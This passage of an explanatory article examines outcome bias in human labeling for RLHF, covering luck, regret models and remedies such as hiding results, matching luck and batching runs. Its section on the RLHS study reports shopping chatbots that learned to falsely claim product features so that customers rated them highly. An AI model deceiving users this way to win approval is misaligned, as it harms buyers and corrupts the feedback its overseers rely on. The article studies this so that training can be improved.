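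The effect may be smaller than this for two reasons. The two effects may overlap when people judge both options together, since someone who has already given the tunnel credit for its result may not also mark down the alternative. The second recording also doesn't really show what the first vehicle missed, because a tunnel could send a second vehicle somewhere else, whereas one spin of the wheel settled what the man in the story would have won. A labeler who kept this in mind would treat the other recording as one example of what can happen in a tunnel, which is useful evidence if they don't know the odds.

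The effect should also be weaker when the segments start in different places, as they generally did for Christiano and colleagues' contractors, because neither segment then shows an option that the other agent had. Starting both segments in the same place makes the agents' choices easier to compare, but it may also make it easier to feel that one agent should have done what the other did.

### Language models as judges

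Some judges are language models. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to choose between answers when they evaluated their method, and Dandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate how safe participants thought the car was, based on their written comments. Neither use tested whether a model favours lucky outcomes, and experiments on people can't settle that question.

Baron and Hershey's method would work well for testing a model for outcome bias. A researcher could describe the bypass operation to the model in two separate conversations, changing only whether the patient survives, and compare the ratings over many repetitions. A model with no access to the other conversation could not copy its earlier answer, as the students in the first experiment could. The researcher would still have to state the odds and rule out private information, as in a test on people.

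## Ways to reduce the influence of outcomes, and their costs

An engineer who wants labels that judge decisions rather than outcomes can hide the results, reword the question, change what labelers compare, average over many runs, or correct for luck afterwards. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on labelers watching agents in a task that involves luck. The exception is rewording the question, which had an unclear effect in the tunnel experiment. The table shows the best evidence so far for the other remedies.

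| Remedy | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the result | Tests on people judging other people |
| State the odds | Tests on people judging other people |
| Judge one case at a time | Tests on people judging other people |
| Draw attention to intentions first | Tests on people judging other people |
| Show likely consequences before asking for a judgment | Training with a language model as judge, then tests on people |
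| Compare batches of runs | Mathematical proof and simulation |
| Collect reasons with labels | Human labels, but no test for outcome bias |
| Cut the recording before chance acts | Proposal only |
| Give both agents the same luck | Proposal only |
| Estimate the effect of luck and correct for it | Proposal only |

### Hiding the result

A result can't influence a rater who hasn't seen it, but hiding it may not make the rater pay more attention to the decision. In Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, principals who hadn't seen the roll seemed to respond more to the worker's effort, though the difference could have been due to chance.

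Courts sometimes withhold information for a similar reason. Brownback and Kuhn note that most American states have some version of the collateral source rule, which stops jurors from learning whether a plaintiff has already received compensation for a loss. Jurors can't opt out of this rule, and labelers probably shouldn't be able to either. Most principals looked at the roll when looking was free. Third parties had nothing at stake, but 55% of them also looked before choosing a punishment, and 22% were willing to pay to look.

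An engineer using recordings could stop the video between the action and its result. In the icy lane, the video would end as the agent sets off from the middle square, with an arrow showing which way it is trying to go. The two recordings of a step toward the goal would then look identical, and a step toward a hole would look worse, wherever the agent ended up.

This works well when a segment contains one important chance event. On a longer crossing, the ice can push the agent sideways at every step, so every position after the first depends partly on luck. The engineer would have to cut the recording into single steps, which takes many more labels and makes plans hard to recognise. For example, an agent that turns away from the goal to avoid a dangerous patch might just look lost.

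Hiding results also takes away information that labelers may need. A labeler who wrongly believes a patch of ice is safe will keep approving of agents that cross it, because they never see one fall. Hiding results therefore suits labelers who already know the task well.

Hiding endings also affects the choice of preference model. If every recording stops before the agent earns any reward, all the partial returns are zero, even though some agents chose well and others badly. An engineer who hides endings should therefore usually fit the labels with the regret model, which scores the agent's choices.

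A compromise is to ask labelers for one label before they see the ending and another after. The difference between the two would show how much the ending affects their labels, although some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Collecting both labels would also take roughly twice as much of their time.

### Stating the odds

Telling labelers the odds should reduce hindsight bias, because they no longer have to guess how likely the outcome was. It won't remove outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey found even in gambles with stated odds. Someone also has to know the odds, which is easy for a game but difficult for a robot in a kitchen.

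An engineer could go further and show people each segment's regret. In the delivery game, where chance played no part, this moved people's preferences toward what the regret model predicts. But calculating regret requires the true reward function, and an engineer who had that wouldn't need labels, so *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* presents the display as a proof of concept.

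Training people to judge by regret is more practical, since the training can use a game with known rewards. But people found calculating regret tiring and didn't carry it over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching labelers to estimate regret by quick intuition instead, an approach they have not tried. In a game with luck, the training would also have to teach people to discount the luck.

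### Judging cases separately or together

Kneer and Machery's participants mostly gave the two mothers identical ratings when they read about both. This suggests that side-by-side comparison could reduce outcome bias, and labelers already compare segments this way.

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, expected comparison to help too, but they found the opposite. Their participants evaluated a person with fair intentions whose action turned out badly, a person with selfish intentions whose action turned out well, or both people together. Those who evaluated both gave *more* weight to the outcomes. People who evaluated only one relied more on intentions, both when rewarding or punishing the person and when judging how valuable it would be to deal with them again. In another of the five experiments, third parties recommended how to allocate funds to investment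 managers, and they too were less biased when they evaluated the managers separately. (Francesca Gino was a co-author, but the other three state on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Gino's papers, that she did not collect any of the data.)

These results are compatible if a comparison draws attention to whatever differs most visibly. The two mothers did the same thing, so readers could easily see that they differed only in luck. The people in Sezer and colleagues' experiments differed in both intentions and outcomes, and the outcomes may have been easier to compare. Sezer and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation made it harder to attend to intentions.

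Most pairs of segments differ in both actions and outcomes, because agents seldom do exactly the same thing twice. Comparing segments side by side may therefore increase outcome bias in ordinary labeling, even if it reduces the bias when the actions are identical.

An engineer could instead ask labelers to score each segment separately. The average of numerical scores can also reflect a rare, large loss, which comparisons tend to understate. But labelers may use the scale differently, so two people who think equally well of a segment may give it a 7 and a 5. Separate evaluation also does not eliminate outcome bias, since Aiyer and colleagues found a large outcome effect among people who each read only one version of the surgery story.

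In Sezer and colleagues' final experiment, drawing people's attention to intentions before they learned the outcomes helped them overcome the bias while still evaluating both cases. For an artificial agent, the nearest equivalent to an intention is the action it chose. Labelers could first see both agents' moves as arrows on a still map and choose the better move, and only then watch the recordings.

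This is one of the more promising remedies because it worked on people making side-by-side judgments, though they were judging fairness, not skill. The extra question would add to the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on each pair. Some actions are also hard to draw. An arrow can show a step on a grid, but not the forces in a robot arm's joints.

### Giving both agents the same luck

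In a simulator, an engineer can use the same random numbers for both segments. If the ice pushes one agent left on its third step, it pushes the other left on its third step too. Agents that start in the same place and take the same actions will then end in the same place, so an outcome-biased labeler has no reason to prefer either.

Matching also helps when the actions differ, as long as luck affects both agents in a similar way. Take the earlier example in which one agent's choices are worth 1 point more and each segment's luck has a standard deviation of 5 points. With independent luck, the better choices have the better outcome 56% of the time. If matching gives the two amounts of luck a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 7.1 points to

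5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 2.2,

and the better choices win 67% of the time.

Matching luck doesn't help when only one agent takes a risk. If one vehicle enters a tunnel that could let it out anywhere and another drives past, the second has no luck to match. Matching may even make such comparisons worse, because the tunnel recording then shows exactly what the second vehicle would have found had it entered. This is a true foregone outcome, like those of the rejected gambles in Baron and Hershey's experiment.

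Outside a simulator, the engineer can give two robots the same starting position and obstacles, but usually not the same gust of wind.

### Asking for reasons

Labelers could also explain their choices. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected preferences for 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, along with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". They trained one neural network to predict both, so that the reasons would help shape the learned reward.

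Robots trained with both this reward and the ordinary task reward reached the goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% for robots trained with the task reward alone. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the rest of the human feedback. Both clips in a pair had the same start, goal and obstacles, but the robot's movements were partly random, and Nayak and colleagues did not test whether luck affected the labels.

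Asking labelers for reasons might expose someone who has misunderstood the question. A labeler who keeps answering "it reached the goal" is probably judging outcomes. Reasons are less likely to expose outcome bias in someone who is trying to judge decisions, as the explanations people gave after the mystery-deck draws suggest. A labeler who has just watched a robot crash may sincerely choose "unsafe" as the reason, even if the robot's decision was sound. A learner trained on the reason as well as the label would then get the same mistake from both.

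### Comparing batches of runs

Luck has less influence on an average than on a single result. If a labeler compares two batches of n runs, the standard deviation of the luck in each average shrinks by a factor of √n. The table shows this effect for the agents whose choices differ by 1 point, assuming independent luck and a labeler who always picks the batch with the better average.

| Runs in each batch | Standard deviation of the difference in luck | Chance that the better agent has the better average |
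|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 56% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 61% |
| 25 | 1.4 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.7 | 92% |
| 136 | 0.6 | 95% |

Reaching the same 95% with single pairs took about 210 labels, so batches save some runs here but don't change the eventual answer. Batches matter more when luck is lopsided, because extra labels on single runs can then make a learner more confident in the wrong action.

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, give an example in which the action that is better on average usually looks worse in a single run. The worse action always leads to a reward of 1. The better action leads to a reward of D with probability 1/D, and otherwise to a reward slightly below 1.

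Let D be 10 and the lower reward 0.5. The risky action is then worth

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45

on average, yet it beats the safe action in only 10% of single comparisons. In a batch of up to ten runs, one win is enough to raise its average above 1, so the chance that it looks better is the chance of at least one win.

| Runs in each batch | Chance that the risky action looks better |
|---|---|
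| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |

Labelers would need to see at least seven runs of each action before most of their labels favoured the better one. This fits a simulation by Zhang and colleagues of a similar task with D = 10. Their learning algorithm settled on a worse policy with batches of two or four runs, but found the best policy with large batches.

They also prove that the best action wins most comparisons if the batch size is a large enough multiple of (D/Δ)², where D is now the largest possible reward and Δ is the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action and any other. Halving the gap therefore requires batches four times as large. In the simulation, increasing the batch size at first reduced the total number of runs needed, because each comparison became more reliable, but later increased it, because each comparison used so many runs.

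Zhang and colleagues argue that people should not find batches much harder to judge than single runs if the batches are not too large. They did not test this, and their simulated evaluator always identified the higher average correctly. Real labelers might remember one spectacular crash and forget nine uneventful trips. Large batches would also be slow to label, since watching 136 pairs at about four seconds each would take about nine minutes and produce one label.

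A tally such as "reached the goal in 14 of 20 runs" would be much quicker to read. But a program would have to recognise success to count it, and engineers often use labelers because they can't write such a program.

### Estimating the effect of luck

Instead of trying to prevent outcome bias, an engineer could measure it and correct for it. The regret model ignores luck, and the model based on change in expected return counts luck in full. A model between the two would score each segment as

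score = −regret + w × luck,

where w is 0 for labelers who judge only decisions and 1 for labelers who judge only outcomes. The logistic rule then gives

log-odds of preferring A = b × [(regret of B − regret of A) + w × (luck of A − luck of B)].

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. The parameter b measures how consistently labelers choose the option with the higher score.

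To estimate w, the engineer needs pairs that differ only in luck, such as two vehicles that enter the same tunnel from the same square. The regrets cancel in these pairs, which leaves b × w × the difference in luck. To estimate b, the engineer also needs pairs without luck in which one agent chose better.

Suppose 73% of labelers prefer the luckier vehicle when the difference in luck is 4 points. The log-odds are then about 1, so b × w is about 0.25. Suppose also that, in pairs without luck, 73% prefer the vehicle whose choices were 1 point better. Then b is also about 1, so w is about 0.25, and 4 points of good luck influence labelers as much as a decision that is 1 point better.

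If labelers always chose the luckier of two identical decisions, those pairs would show that w is above zero but not how large it is. The engineer would then need pairs in which the better decision had the worse luck, to find the point at which labelers switch from choosing the luckier decision to choosing the better one.

All of these estimates require known rewards and odds, so the engineer would have to measure w in a practice game and assume it also applies to the real task. That is a big assumption, because training in regret did not carry over from one game to another. A single weight may also be too simple, because good and bad outcomes don't always matter equally. Even with a reliable weight, the engineer would need to know the odds in the real task to work out how lucky each segment was.

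Randomly hiding the endings from some labelers would avoid part of this problem. Comparing their labels with everyone else's would show the effect of seeing the ending in the real task, without anyone needing to know the rewards. It would not show how much of that effect was bias and how much was useful information. The engineer would also have to record what each labeler saw. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner et al., 2024) includes this in its description of feedback, in which a label depends on the state of the interface as well as on the labeler and the agent.

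### The case for showing consequences

Labelers who have too little information may reward an agent for making things look good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with chatbots that give advice, mainly to shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when only the chatbot has access to the specifications. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has this feature, the customer may leave the conversation happy and discover the truth only after buying it.

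Hindsight simulation shows evaluators the likely consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking for their feedback. A language model plays the customer and decides what to buy, and a simulation then shows how the purchase turned out. The chatbot's claims can affect what the customer buys, but not what the simulation shows about the product, so raising false hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's feedback.

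Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping chatbots, using 10,000 comparisons for each type of advice. Each shopping scenario had three products, each with a price and eight features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the simulator and the judge. When it judged conversations as soon as they ended, the chatbots' satisfaction ratings rose during training while the customers' purchases got worse.

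Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots, half with each kind. Participants rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement they had been given, and buyers could return the product. A purchase scored −1 if it failed the requirement. Otherwise, it scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0.

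| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots made equally good first impressions, but one gave much better advice. This is strong evidence that training a chatbot on judgments made after seeing consequences can improve it. The evidence is weaker for human labelers, because a language model made all the judgments used in training.

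These results are consistent with the case for hiding luck. The television lacked 8K resolution all along, and the chatbot had the specifications. Customers who learned this had good reason to lower their ratings, because they found out something about the chatbot's conduct that they couldn't have known before. A labeler who has seen which way the agent stepped and knows the odds learns nothing more about its conduct from a slip on the ice.

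The foreseeable consequences of a recommendation differ from a single outcome, which depends partly on luck. Suppose one chatbot recommends a laptop with a 2% chance of failing within a year, and another recommends an otherwise identical laptop with a 10% chance. If a labeler sees one simulated purchase of each, there is an 88% chance that both work, and the labeler learns almost nothing. There is also about a 2% chance that the better laptop fails and the worse one works, which would mislead the labeler. Telling the labeler that 2 in 100 of one laptop fail, compared with 10 in 100 of the other, conveys the foreseeable consequences without the luck of a single purchase.

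Hindsight simulation could let luck influence judgments again if evaluators saw only one simulated result. Liang and colleagues' mathematical argument for the method concerns a customer's average outcome, but their judge compared pairs of conversations, and comparisons can understate rare, large losses. This matters little when a television either has a feature or lacks it, but to judge advice about investments or surgery, evaluators would need to see a range of results, each appearing about as often as it would in reality. The simulator would also have to be accurate, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

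Whether to judge by outcomes also depends on how much trial and error is practical. Tomasik (2013), in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?*, argues that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but that expected value is the better standard when people have strong prior knowledge or when repeated attempts are impractical. An agent in a simulator can attempt a task thousands of times, so its average result is excellent evidence about its policy. A surgical robot can't learn that way, so its engineers have more reason to ask experts about each decision.

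Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of labels for outcomes and decisions. In their lottery example, the outcome labels show that winning is better than losing, and the decision labels show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Training on both sets would provide more information than training on either one, provided that labelers can judge outcomes and decisions separately.
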